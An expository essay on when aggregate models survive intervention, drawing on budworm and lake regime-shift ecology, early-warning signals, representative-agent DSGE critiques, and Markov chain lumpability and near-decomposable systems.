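Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and Holling modelled these outbreaks in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems* (1978). They separated a fast variable, the number of budworm, from a slow one, the growth of the forest. Budworm can multiply several times in a year, while trees take decades to mature, so the researchers could hold the forest fixed, find the levels at which the budworm population would settle, and then ask how those levels change as the forest grows. Mathematicians have proved theorems about when this kind of separation is valid.

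Let B be the number of budworm. Their equation for a fixed forest is

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − βB²/(α² + B²).

The first term is the growth formula from Schaefer's fishery model. The second is the number that birds and other predators eat. It rises steeply at first and then levels off at β, because each predator can eat only so much. Both K and α are proportional to the amount of foliage, since more foliage feeds more budworm and makes them harder to find. If x stands for B/α, the population is in balance when

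R(1 − x/Q) = x/(1 + x²), where R = rα/β and Q = K/α.

Q doesn't change as the forest grows, but R increases in proportion to the foliage. While R is small, predators keep x low. If Q is 20, for example, the low state disappears when R reaches 0.527, and x jumps from 1.06 to 17.9. The budworm then strip and kill the trees. The outbreak doesn't collapse until R falls to 0.198, when the forest has lost about 62% of its foliage. The trees then begin to grow back, and the cycle can start again.

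A model of the budworm alone, with the forest held constant, could show that both a low and a high population are possible, but not why the budworm shifts between them every few decades. Holling reports that real outbreaks also depended on the weather, beginning only after a run of unusually dry years in a mature forest. Ludwig and colleagues' full model is still highly aggregated, describing a forest with three quantities: the budworm, the total surface area of the branches and the condition of the trees.

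A measure of total grazing on Caribbean coral reefs would have left out which species did the grazing, and this mattered. Scheffer and colleagues explain that intensive fishing had removed many of the fish that eat seaweed. The sea urchin *Diadema antillarum*, which competed with those fish for food, became more common as they declined. When a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the seaweed down and coral began to recolonise the bare patches. A disease then killed most of the urchins, and with few fish left to replace them, brown seaweed quickly overgrew the reefs.

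Suppose two reefs each have 100 units of grazing. Fish and urchins contribute 50 each on the first reef, while fish contribute 5 and urchins 95 on the second. A disease that kills 95% of the urchins leaves 52.5 units of grazing on the first reef and 9.75 on the second. A model based on total grazing would treat the two reefs as identical until the disease arrived. The two-group economy has the same problem, and here counting fish and urchins separately does help.

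Lake Veluwe may have a similar weakness. Ibelings and colleagues argue that its clear water depends heavily on a few species, especially stoneworts and zebra mussels, and that managing them carefully is as important as controlling nutrients.

### Why an approaching jump might give a warning

Past data might still show that a tipping point is near, even if they cannot reveal the shape of the curve. In 2001, Scheffer and colleagues thought that early-warning signals were difficult to obtain. By 2009, Scheffer and another group of colleagues were more hopeful. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* proposed looking for critical slowing down, a general effect in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

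The lake model shows why this happens. After a small disturbance, phosphorus returns to its balance point at a rate

λ = b − (slope of the recycling curve at that point).

Well below the tipping point, a little extra phosphorus hardly changes recycling, so λ is close to b. Nearer the tipping point, the same addition causes more recycling, which offsets part of the loss and lowers λ. At the tipping point, the added recycling fully offsets the added loss, so λ is zero and the lake stops recovering from small disturbances.

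Few monitoring programmes can disturb a lake and time its recovery, but weather disturbs lakes continually. As recovery slows, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises. The effects of successive shocks also accumulate, so variance rises. For small random shocks of constant strength, variance is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the recovery rate, and the correlation between values one unit of time apart is e^(−λ).

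| Inflow (a) | Time for half of a small disturbance to disappear | Variance relative to a = 0.3 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 0.500 | 0.74 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.600 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.650 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.659 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 0.89 |

This method requires no knowledge of the recycling curve, but most of the change comes very late. In this example, variance is only 40% above its starting value when the inflow is nine-tenths of the way to the critical level. A manager also needs time to act. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six possible indicators on a model of lake pollution to see whether they would allow a manager to prevent the shift, and identified how quickly the system reacts to new management as a key factor.

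### An experiment on a whole lake

Carpenter and colleagues tested the theory in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Peter Lake in Michigan was full of small fish that eat water fleas and other tiny animals. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to push the lake towards a different food web. They left neighbouring Paul Lake alone and monitored both.

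Peter Lake's food web did change. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, in frequent measurements of chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. Paul Lake had the same weather, so weather alone cannot easily explain the difference between the lakes.

This is strong evidence that the signals can appear in a real ecosystem, but weaker evidence that they would be useful elsewhere. The study used one experimental lake and one comparison lake, and the researchers knew a shift was likely because they were trying to cause it. A government agency would usually take measurements less often and have no comparison lake or advance knowledge of the outcome.

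### Shifts without warnings and warnings without shifts

Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (2010) that only a limited class of systems should show these signals. The standard theory assumes that a system moves smoothly towards its balance point, like a ball rolling in a valley whose sides gradually become less steep. In their models, strong nonlinearity and a variable environment broke that assumption, and the models changed state without any of the usual signals.

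Even a system that fits the standard theory can change without warning if a large shock pushes it across the boundary. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, add that a shift may also come without slowing down if conditions change too fast for the ecosystem to keep up. In some models, recovery speeds up before the shift, so variance and autocorrelation fall. Slowing down can also be a false alarm, because it can precede a smooth change that involves no second stable state.

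In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Hastings identified a bias in how researchers had tested the signals. Many studies began with a famous collapse and looked for warnings in the earlier data. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the ones that had changed state by chance. The usual indicators gave false alarms unusually often in these cases, because a chance transition requires a run of shocks in the same direction, which can look like slow recovery. A historical study that includes only collapses will therefore make the indicators seem better than they are, a problem that experiments with replicates avoid.

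O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, reduced this bias by including lakes that had not collapsed. They analysed 18 long plankton records from nine lakes, one for algae and one for tiny animals in each lake. Several contained abrupt changes, but only four, each from a different lake, met the study's criteria for a jump between alternative stable states. They call these classifications a best guess, because observations alone cannot establish the mechanism.

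They then tested how well different methods distinguished records that led to such a jump from records that did not. They prepared the data in whichever way gave each method its best chance. The best method, which combined several species, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. A common method based on one species at a time was right only 29% of the time with yearly data.

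One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the approaching jumps in monthly data, but it also raised false alarms for 80% of the series that did not lead to a jump. O'Brien and colleagues had 44 series that led to a jump and 242 that did not. At those rates, only about 17% of the model's alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm for every series. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that managers track general measures of stability instead, since a loss of stability is a concern whether or not a tipping point exists.

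### How common are thresholds?

Warning signals for abrupt change are of little use if most ecosystems do not change abruptly. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Each measurement compared an ecosystem under pressure with one that was not.

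In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the response changed as the pressure increased. If ecosystems often crossed thresholds, responses should also have become much more variable above some level of pressure, but only three meta-analyses showed a pattern consistent with that. None showed the two separate clusters of responses expected from two stable states. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that gradual change with a lot of variation describes the data better. They also worried that a belief in safe thresholds leads people to underestimate small pressures, some of which had very large effects.

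Their tests have a serious limitation. When they generated artificial data containing thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide the thresholds from the tests. In a published reply, Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) stressed that thresholds also vary between ecosystems. If a thousand lakes each flip at a different inflow, spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, the share of turbid lakes will rise in a straight line from zero to 100% across that range, even though each lake flips abruptly. The smooth average is correct for the thousand lakes together, but a manager who relied on it for any one lake would be badly misled.

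The reply is convincing about what the pooled data can rule out, but it does not show that thresholds are common. Lade and colleagues rely on other evidence for that, including experiments and case studies. They also argue that knowing a threshold exists can be useful even if nobody knows where it is, and cite behavioural experiments in which people sharing a resource avoided crossing one. But Hillebrand and colleagues' practical objection remains, because a regulator who has to set a pollution limit needs a number.

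Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and North America in *Nature Communications*. In data from single years, lakes with similar nutrient levels had very different amounts of chlorophyll, which might seem to support the idea of two states. Averaging over several years removes the effects of unusual years, so Davidson and colleagues reasoned that it should make two real states easier to see. If the variation is only temporary, averaging should instead bring the lakes closer to a single line.

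They checked this reasoning on simulated lakes and then applied it to the real ones. With five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, and the lakes showed no sign of forming two groups. Differences between the lakes' thresholds cannot easily explain this result, because if every lake were either clear or turbid, there should still have been two groups, whatever nutrient level made each lake flip.

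Only 99 lakes in the study had enough data for a five-year average. When Davidson and colleagues looked only at the middle range of nutrient levels, where two states are most likely, 27 lakes remained and the results were much less certain. An average can also blur a jump that happens partway through the five years. The main comparison was between lakes, so it did not directly test whether a single lake follows different paths as nutrients rise and fall.

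Plants in Lake Veluwe disappeared at one phosphorus level and returned at a lower one, but a long delay could produce the same pattern. Fish and plants can take 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients. If phosphorus falls faster than that, plants will seem to return at a lower level even if the lake has only one stable state for each nutrient level. To tell a delay from two stable states, researchers would have to keep phosphorus between the two critical levels for decades and see whether the plants came back. Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that they could not formally demonstrate cause and effect from field data.

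The disagreement affects what lake managers should do. Daniel Graeber, one of Davidson's co-authors, said in the news report *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that changing the fish population cannot keep a lake clear in the long term, and that the only solution is to keep reducing nutrients. In lakes where nutrients stayed high, the benefits of removing fish have typically faded within 5 to 10 years. The one-variable model also predicts this fading if the inflow is above 0.660, because the lake then has no clear state to settle into. The fading is therefore evidence against alternative states only in lakes whose nutrient levels should have allowed both states. On either view, removing fish from a heavily polluted lake is a poor substitute for reducing the pollution.

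Some evidence for alternative states on land is stronger. *Alternative stable states of microbiome structure and soil ecosystem functions* (2025) cites worldwide surveys in which tree cover is usually around 80% (forest) or around 20% (savanna), with little in between. *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* (2024) found a similar split between evergreen and deciduous forests that the environment alone could not explain. It also found that trees surrounded by others of their own leaf type grew 4 to 43% faster, and that four to seven times as many young trees became established. In simulations, such feedbacks were enough to produce two stable states and hysteresis.

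When rainfall declines in drylands, plants can form patches and bare ground can spread between them. Recent theory predicted that this rearrangement, which a model of average plant cover alone cannot represent, would let vegetation thin out gradually instead of collapsing. Yet about half of the world's drylands show abrupt shifts, according to *Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization* (2026). Its simulations combine the patches with variable rainfall and plant evolution, which bring back much of the risk of abrupt collapse that spatial models had seemed to remove. In about 54% of the simulated transitions, at least half of the vegetation disappeared abruptly.

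An ecosystem can lose many species abruptly without a feedback or a second stable state. *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss* (2025) considers the case where many species in one place have almost the same upper temperature limit. A little warming beyond that limit eliminates many of them at once, even though each species responds only to its own limit. These losses should stop growing once the warming stops, apart from delays, whereas a feedback can keep an ecosystem in its new state even after conditions improve. They may also be easier to predict. In theory, a list of the species' temperature limits would be enough, although a long record of the total number of species would give little warning.

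## Models rebuilt on individual choice, and the aggregation left inside them, 1985 to 2026

Lucas's followers rebuilt macroeconomic models on people's preferences and firms' technology. They hoped these would stay fixed when policy changed, as a species' temperature limit does when the climate warms. But most of their models contained only one household, so the models had their own aggregation problem.

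### How the new models work

Economists call them dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, or DSGE models. People in the model plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and prices adjust so that all markets balance at once. A typical household likes consumption and dislikes work, and it chooses its hours of work H so that

H = B^(1+ν) × [(1 − τ)W/C]^ν.

Here W is the wage, τ the tax rate on wages, C consumption and B the household's willingness to work. The exponent ν is the labour supply elasticity. If ν is 0.4, a 1% rise in take-home pay relative to consumption raises hours by about 0.4%. To judge a tax change, an economist estimates ν and B from past data, puts in the new τ and solves the whole model again. Hours change with the policy, as Lucas said behaviour would, but the economist assumes that ν and B stay the same. The central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain were among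 the first to adopt models of this kind.

Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, asked whether a DSGE model would have served policymakers better in the 1970s than a Phillips curve did. He estimated a standard one on American data from 1948 to 1967, then re-estimated it as he added one year at a time. At first, the estimates implied that a cut in interest rates raised output by nearly 2.5% for each extra point of inflation, averaged over three years. With data up to 1973, after the Federal Reserve had loosened policy, the figure was 1.4%. A simple Phillips curve shifted in much the same way over those years. One supposedly deep parameter, the strength of households' consumption habits, rose from 0.47 in the sample ending in 1970 to 0.75 in the sample ending in 1973.

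Hurtado could not show that the policy change caused the shift, since so much else happened in those years. People's preferences may have changed, or the model may have described them wrongly, possibly because it uses a single household to represent all of them.

### What one household leaves out

Economists call this imaginary household, which stands for all the others, a representative agent. In 1985 John Geweke pointed out that its users presume "the aggregator function is structural with respect to the policy intervention" (quoted in Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*). The aggregator function is the rule that turns many households' choices into one total. It is not structural in the two-group economy, because a transfer changes how the two spending rates combine. Altissimo, Siviero and Terlizzese (2002), in *How Deep are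 the Deep Parameters?*, built on Geweke's work to show that when people differ, the representative agent's estimated parameters depend on policy.

In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Kevin Hoover calls representative-agent models "just as aggregative" as the Keynesian models they replaced. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, wanted to give the representative agent "a decent burial". He thought the conditions that guarantee a group will behave like one person were wildly implausible. One example is that everyone has identical preferences and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, likewise find that a representative agent with the same preference structure as the population can exist only if individual preferences are strongly restricted.

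Kirman's most striking objection is that even a representative agent that always buys exactly what the population buys can disagree with everyone in it about which of two situations is better. He cites a 1984 example by Michael Jerison, in which two consumers each receive a fixed share of total income. Both prefer what they buy in situation B to what they buy in situation A, but the representative agent whose purchases match their combined purchases prefers A.

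No purchase contradicts this. Both consumers prefer what they buy in situation B, so neither could have afforded it in situation A, and the combined B purchases were unaffordable there too. The combined A purchases were likewise too expensive in situation B, so the agent never chooses between the two when it can afford both. Its ranking comes from preferences that economists have fitted to total purchases, which need not reflect how well off either consumer is. A government that used the agent to choose between policies could pick the one that everybody likes less.

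### A test in an economy whose workings are known

None of this shows how large the errors are. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide needed an economy in which they knew the right answers, so they simulated one. (Their 2010 paper is the source of the figures below; the journal version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, appeared in 2013.)

All households in the model have the same preferences, but their productivity at work varies unpredictably and they cannot insure against a bad spell. They can save, or borrow up to half a year's average earnings. Each quarter, a household works either a fixed number of hours or not at all, and on average 60% of households work. Wealth is unequal, though less so than in the United States. The richest fifth of households own 62% of it, compared with 76% in an American survey from 1984. The only economy-wide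 shock is to productivity.

Chang and colleagues then put themselves in the position of an economist who sees only total output, consumption and employment. They fitted a representative-agent model to 200 quarters of these totals. They gave this economist some help, including the exact tax rates and the correct depreciation rate for capital.

The representative-agent model fitted very well by the usual standard. Economists often judge a DSGE model by comparing it with a vector autoregression, a flexible statistical model that predicts each series from the past values of all the series. The odds favoured the representative-agent model by a factor of e²³, or about ten billion to one. When Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with actual American data, the odds favoured the autoregression by a factor of e⁴⁶.

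The model fit well partly because it attributed about 38% of the variation in hours worked to random changes in the household's tastes, although nobody's tastes changed in the simulated economy. These "preference shocks" were actually aggregation error. Economists routinely include such shocks in models of real economies, so the good fit would not have aroused suspicion.

The estimated aggregate labour supply elasticity was 1.72, while each household's own elasticity was 0.4. When people can't vary their hours, total employment depends on how many of them are nearly indifferent between working and not working at the going wage. The number of such people has little to do with how flexible any one household is, but it can change when taxes do.

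Chang and colleagues therefore simulated the economy again under five other tax regimes, with the same sequence of shocks, and refitted the model each time. They used 2,500 quarters to keep sampling error small. In the benchmark, which follows American policy in 1984, the tax rates were 29% on wages and 35% on income from capital, and the government paid out 36% of its revenue in equal transfers to all households. The regimes named "1960" and "2004" use both tax rates and the transfer share from those years.

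| Tax regime | Share of households working | Labour supply elasticity (90% interval) | Discount rate (% a year) | Average productivity (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60% | 2.14 (2.01 to 2.26) | 2.77 | −0.26 |
| Wage tax cut to 22% | 64% | 1.44 (1.38 to 1.51) | 2.56 | −0.28 |
| Capital tax raised to 47% | 60% | 2.23 (2.11 to 2.36) | 2.74 | −0.25 |
| Transfers raised to 50% | 57% | 3.58 (3.28 to 3.87) | 2.84 | −0.23 |
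| 1960 | 66% | 1.22 (1.17 to 1.26) | 2.53 | −0.30 |
| 2004 | 60% | 2.10 (2.00 to 2.20) | 2.75 | −0.26 |

Structural parameters would be the same in every row, apart from sampling error, but the estimates in the last three columns vary with the share of households working. The elasticity nearly triples between the 1960 regime and the one with high transfers. A cut in the wage tax draws in people who are less productive than those already employed, so average productivity falls. It also leaves fewer people close to indifferent between working and not working, so employment responds less to further changes in wages. The higher capital tax barely changes who works, and the elasticity and average productivity hardly move.

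### How far the predictions missed

An economist in 1984 would have had only the benchmark estimates. The next table compares predictions from those estimates with the simulated outcomes under each new regime. The welfare effect is the percentage change in everyone's consumption that would be worth as much, on average, as the policy change. Both columns compare long-run averages and ignore the transition.

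| Change from the benchmark | Employment: predicted (90% interval) | Employment: actual | Welfare: predicted (90% interval) | Welfare: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut | 2.96 to 3.15% | 6.06% | 6.60 to 6.68% | 4.51% |
| Capital tax rise | −0.31 to −0.28% | −0.23% | −3.52 to −3.25% | −2.61% |
| More transfers | −3.22 to −3.04% | −5.45% | 3.10 to 3.18% | 5.80% |
| 1960 | 5.18 to 5.51% | 9.44% | 0.16 to 0.44% | −3.09% |
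| 2004 | −0.21 to −0.20% | −0.21% | 3.75 to 3.79% | 4.07% |

The intervals are narrow and almost always miss the true values. They account for uncertainty about the parameters under the old regime, but not for the chance that the new regime will change them. The errors were large enough to mislead a government about which policy to choose. The model's predictions favored the wage tax cut, but higher transfers would have done more good. The model also predicted that a return to the 1960 regime would make people slightly better off, but that regime was the worst of the five. It undervalued transfers because its single household needs no insurance, whereas transfers protect poor households that have reached their borrowing limit.

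The employment forecast would have been too low even with a more accurate elasticity ν. With the other estimates unchanged, the model's long-run equations imply that the wage tax cut multiplies employment by 1.049^(ν/(1+ν)). The predicted rise therefore can't exceed 4.9%, however large ν is, but employment actually rose by 6.1%.

Chang and colleagues widened the intervals to allow for parameter shifts of a plausible size. For the wage tax cut and the higher transfers, the wider intervals covered the true changes in output and consumption, but not those in employment or welfare. Widening the intervals is more honest about the uncertainty, but the modeller has to guess the size of the shifts in advance.

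We can infer little about the United States from the size of these errors, because hours vary only about a third as much in the simulation as in American data, and the same model fitted to American data gives an elasticity of 0.34. But the experiment does show that a representative-agent model can pass a demanding test of fit and still fail as a guide to policy. Some economists have since directly estimated models with many households that differ from one another, and they disagree about how much this improves the fit to aggregate data. Fit is a poor test of whether the differences between households matter for a tax reform, because the model without them also fitted well in this experiment.

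### When one household is good enough

The failure depends on two features of the simulated economy, which are that people can't choose their hours and can't insure themselves. An, Chang and Kim (2008) removed these features one at a time in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*

Suppose first that people can choose any number of hours. Take households that earn the same wage w but own different amounts, and let e be the elasticity they share and ψ their dislike of work. A household that consumes c works [w/(ψc)]^e hours. Averaged over all households, this becomes

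H = [w/(ψC)]^e × average of (c/C)^(−e),

where H and C are average hours and average consumption. The first factor is what a representative agent would do, and the second is the aggregation error. If a boom raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, every ratio c/C stays the same, and so does the error. This is the case in which the two groups' incomes rise and fall together. In the simulation the error varied only 9% as much as output, and the totals gave nearly the right value for the individual elasticity.

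With full insurance but fixed hours, the totals imply an elasticity of about 1.2. No individual has that elasticity, but it describes the choices of a planner who gives everyone equal weight, so a consistent representative agent exists. The estimates become nonsensical only when insurance is incomplete and hours are fixed, because they then imply an agent who often works longer when wages are low. When An and colleagues used American data for 1964 to 2003, they got similarly nonsensical estimates. This suggests that the real economy may have both restrictions, although slow-moving wages could produce the same result.

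These tests used ordinary booms and slumps, but Chang and colleagues also changed taxes in both of the easier economies. With flexible hours, the estimated elasticity was 0.37 in the benchmark, 0.37 after the wage tax cut and 0.38 with higher transfers. The discount rate still moved, from 2.72% to 2.45% after the tax cut and 2.81% with higher transfers, so even this model was not fully structural. With full insurance, the three elasticities were 1.42, 1.33 and 1.53. Weighting each hour of work by the worker's productivity, another partial remedy, also steadied the estimates. Statisticians would struggle to do this for a real economy, because age, schooling and other recorded characteristics explain barely 40% of the differences in wages.

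A wrong model can also be useful for choosing policy even when its parameters shift with policy. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, simulated an economy in which firms pay a fixed cost to change a price, under two monetary policies that resembled American policy before and after Volcker. They then fitted a simpler model in which each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price each quarter. Some of the supposedly structural parameters shifted by economically meaningful amounts, yet a central bank that used the simpler model to choose its policy did almost as well as it could have. Yagihashi (2011), in another paper with the same main title, fitted a model that misdescribed credit markets instead, and changed the inflation target. The parameters shifted a lot, but the added welfare loss was again small.

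*New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?* (Auclert, Rigato and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation. For small shocks, total inflation behaves almost identically in the two kinds of pricing model, as long as the economist picks a suitable chance of a price change. Another likely reason is that a central bank loses little by missing its best policy slightly. If the loss grows with the square of the error, halving the error cuts the loss by three quarters. The tax experiment was a harder test because the model had to rank very different regimes and put a number on each.

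### Predicting a new rule from measured shocks

All these models are attempts to find parameters that a policy will not change. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a method that does not need such parameters. It uses the measured effects of policy shocks, which are departures from the central bank's usual rule. Some shocks are immediate surprises, and others are announcements about later periods.

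The idea is that people care about where interest rates are going, not whether a rule or a one-off decision takes them there. Any new rule implies some expected path of rates. If an economist can combine shocks to the old rule to produce the same expected path, the combination will have the same effects as the new rule.

Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, work through a small example in which the central bank normally raises its rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation. A shock to costs pushes up inflation for two periods, and they ask what would have happened if the bank had promised to leave its rate alone.

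| Event | Inflation now | Inflation next period | Rate now | Rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock under the old rule | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Surprise rate rise now | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Rate rise announced for next period | −0.22 | −0.48 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Cost shock, minus 2.19 × the surprise, minus 1.1 × the announcement | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The weights in the last row keep the rate at zero in both periods. They give inflation of 1.99 and then 1.00, exactly as the full model does under the new rule, although the calculation uses none of the model's equations. This match depends on the announcement. An economist who instead cancelled the rate changes with a fresh surprise in each period would predict inflation of only 1.47 now, because people would still expect the old rule to apply next period, which is the kind of error the Lucas critique describes.

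The result depends on two assumptions. First, the economy must be linear, so that a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. This makes the method suitable for comparing ways of smoothing booms and slumps, but not for judging a new inflation target. Second, policy must affect people only through its expected path. Many modern models satisfy this assumption, including some with very unequal households, so the method doesn't need a representative agent. But the sellers in Lucas's own model don't satisfy it, because the policy rule affects what they infer from their own prices as well as what they expect.

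In practice, matching a path of any length requires a different shock for every period, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series, one of short-lived interest rate changes and one of gradual ones, and chose the combination that came closest to the new rule. For a shock to investment, they could closely imitate several rules, but not a fixed interest rate.

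Fujiwara and Pagan accept the theory but doubt that anyone can apply it. Their example has three kinds of shock and only two observed series, so the data alone cannot separate the shocks. McKay and Wolf use shock series that other researchers constructed from outside information, which avoids the problem if those series are accurate. Fujiwara and Pagan think it very unlikely that the procedure recovers the true shocks. They also find it plausible that monetary policy works partly through channels other than the interest rate, in which case the method would give wrong answers even with perfect measurements.

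### The inflation forecasts of 2021 to 2023

When inflation rose after the Covid-19 pandemic, central banks were using their models well outside the range of the previous three decades. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% the following April, but it peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. In June 2021 the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected that American inflation, on the Fed's preferred measure, would be 2.1% in 2022, but it was above 5.5%.

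The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but other forecasters had made similar mistakes. He attributed much of the error to large shocks that forecasters could hardly have foreseen, such as the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also criticised the Bank's outdated software and its main model, whose shortcomings staff had to make up for with their own judgement.

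More detail by sector would have helped with part of this. Suppose energy makes up 5% of household spending and its price doubles. The price index rises by 5% even if no other price changes, and an equation linking total inflation to unemployment would miss that rise. A separate energy equation could capture it only if the forecaster knew the future price of energy, and forecasters in November 2021 did not know that a war would begin in February.

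Dividing the economy by sector explains less about how quickly other firms then passed on their higher costs. Data on individual firms show that they are more likely to change a price when it is far from the one they want. Suppose 25% of firms change their prices in a normal quarter, but 50% do so in the quarter after a big rise in costs. A model estimated in normal times will then predict only about half of that quarter's price increases, and so will a model with fifty sectors if each sector keeps its normal rate. The near-equivalence that Auclert and colleagues found does not apply here, because it holds only for small shocks. As with the lake, the forecaster needs to know where the curve bends, and years of stable inflation provide little data on that.

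## The mathematics of when an aggregate survives intervention, 1960 to 2025

From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians, economists, ecologists and computer scientists worked out when a summary can replace the details of a system. The early results concern prediction, particularly when the present value of a total is enough to forecast its future. Later results also cover deliberate changes to the system, and define exactly what it means for an aggregate model to be right about an intervention.

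### Closure

An aggregate is closed if its present value is enough on its own to predict its future values. This requires all micro-states with the same aggregate value to lead to the same aggregate future. Total income in the two-group economy is not closed. When it is 2,100, spending is 1,090 if the spenders have the extra 100 and 1,010 if the savers have it, and next year's incomes depend on that spending.

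Kreinovich and Shpak, in *Computational Aspects of Aggregation in Biological Systems*, point out that a closed aggregate can still be useless. In any system that changes continuously, one can define an aggregate as the time left until some variable reaches a chosen value. This aggregate falls by one second every second, so its future is perfectly predictable, but calculating it requires solving the full system first.

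Useful aggregates can be hard to find, even for linear systems. No one knows of a fast general method for deciding whether a linear system's variables divide into two groups whose weighted totals are closed. Kreinovich and Shpak explain that the weights are easy to work out once the groups are given.

### Grouping the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In the early 1960s the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition for grouping states together, which they called lumpability. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it, a chain is lumpable if, for every pair of groups, all the states in the first group have the same total probability of moving to the second:

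p(group j | x) = p(group j | x′) for all states x and x′ in group i.

In an invented labour market, each person is employed, short-term unemployed or long-term unemployed. The table gives the monthly probabilities of moving between these states.

| From | To employed | To short-term unemployed | To long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Short-term unemployed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
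| Long-term unemployed | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

Both kinds of unemployed people have a 30% chance of finding work each month, so an economist can merge them into one group without losing accuracy. Unemployment settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30), or 6.25%, where monthly job losses equal monthly hires. Long-term unemployed people then make up 40% of the unemployed.

Now suppose a hiring programme raises the long-term unemployed's chance of finding work to 60%. In the first month, 42% of all unemployed people find jobs. An economist who treats that as the new job-finding rate will predict that unemployment settles at 4.5%. But the programme also shrinks the long-term group to a quarter of the unemployed, so the overall rate falls to 37.5% and unemployment settles at 5.1%. Neither group's chances changed after the first month, but the overall rate fell because it now depends on the long-term share, which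 it did not before.

After other interventions, the economist can still treat the two groups as one. If a training scheme halves the flow from short-term to long-term unemployment, total unemployment doesn't change. If a boom raises both groups' chances to 40%, the economist needs a new job-finding rate, but a single rate is still enough.

*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging a Markov chain's states typically destroys the Markov property. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) cites a proof that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", which means that an arbitrarily small change to a lumpable chain can break the condition. The resulting error may still be small. If the two groups' chances of finding work were 30% and 31%, the condition would fail, but a single rate would be wrong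 by at most one percentage point.

Interventions are not random changes either. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* shows that states can be merged if swapping them leaves every transition probability the same. A policy that treats these states alike will therefore preserve the grouping, but one that singles out some of them, as the hiring programme does, may break it.

### Strong links within groups, weak links between them

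An aggregate that is not exactly closed can still be accurate for a time. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied nearly decomposable systems, whose variables interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. They showed that one can represent such a system as a set of independent groups plus an aggregate system with one variable per group.

The best-known illustration is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into offices. Suppose four offices stand in a row, with A1 and A2 in one room and B1 and B2 in the next. Heat flow between two offices in the same room changes the temperature of each by 1 degree an hour for every degree of difference between them. Across the wall between A2 and B1, the rate is 0.01 degrees an hour.

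Both offices in room B start at 10°C, and room A averages 20°C. If the far office, A1, is at 30°C and A2 is at 10°C, no heat crosses the wall at first. If the temperatures of A1 and A2 are swapped, the heat crossing the wall would warm B1 by 0.2 degrees an hour. The room averages imply 0.1 in both cases, so they initially predict the heat flow poorly. But the difference between two offices in the same room halves about every 20 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes nearly three days to halve. After an hour the rates in the two cases are roughly 0.09 and 0.11, and after three hours they are almost equal.

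Iwasaki and Bhandari's *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* describes the four stages that Ando and Simon identified. Each group first moves towards its own internal balance, almost independently of the others, and then reaches it. The groups then drift slowly towards an overall balance while each keeps its internal proportions, and finally the whole system settles. In the building, one thermometer per room is too few in the first stage, just enough in the second and third, and more than necessary in the last.

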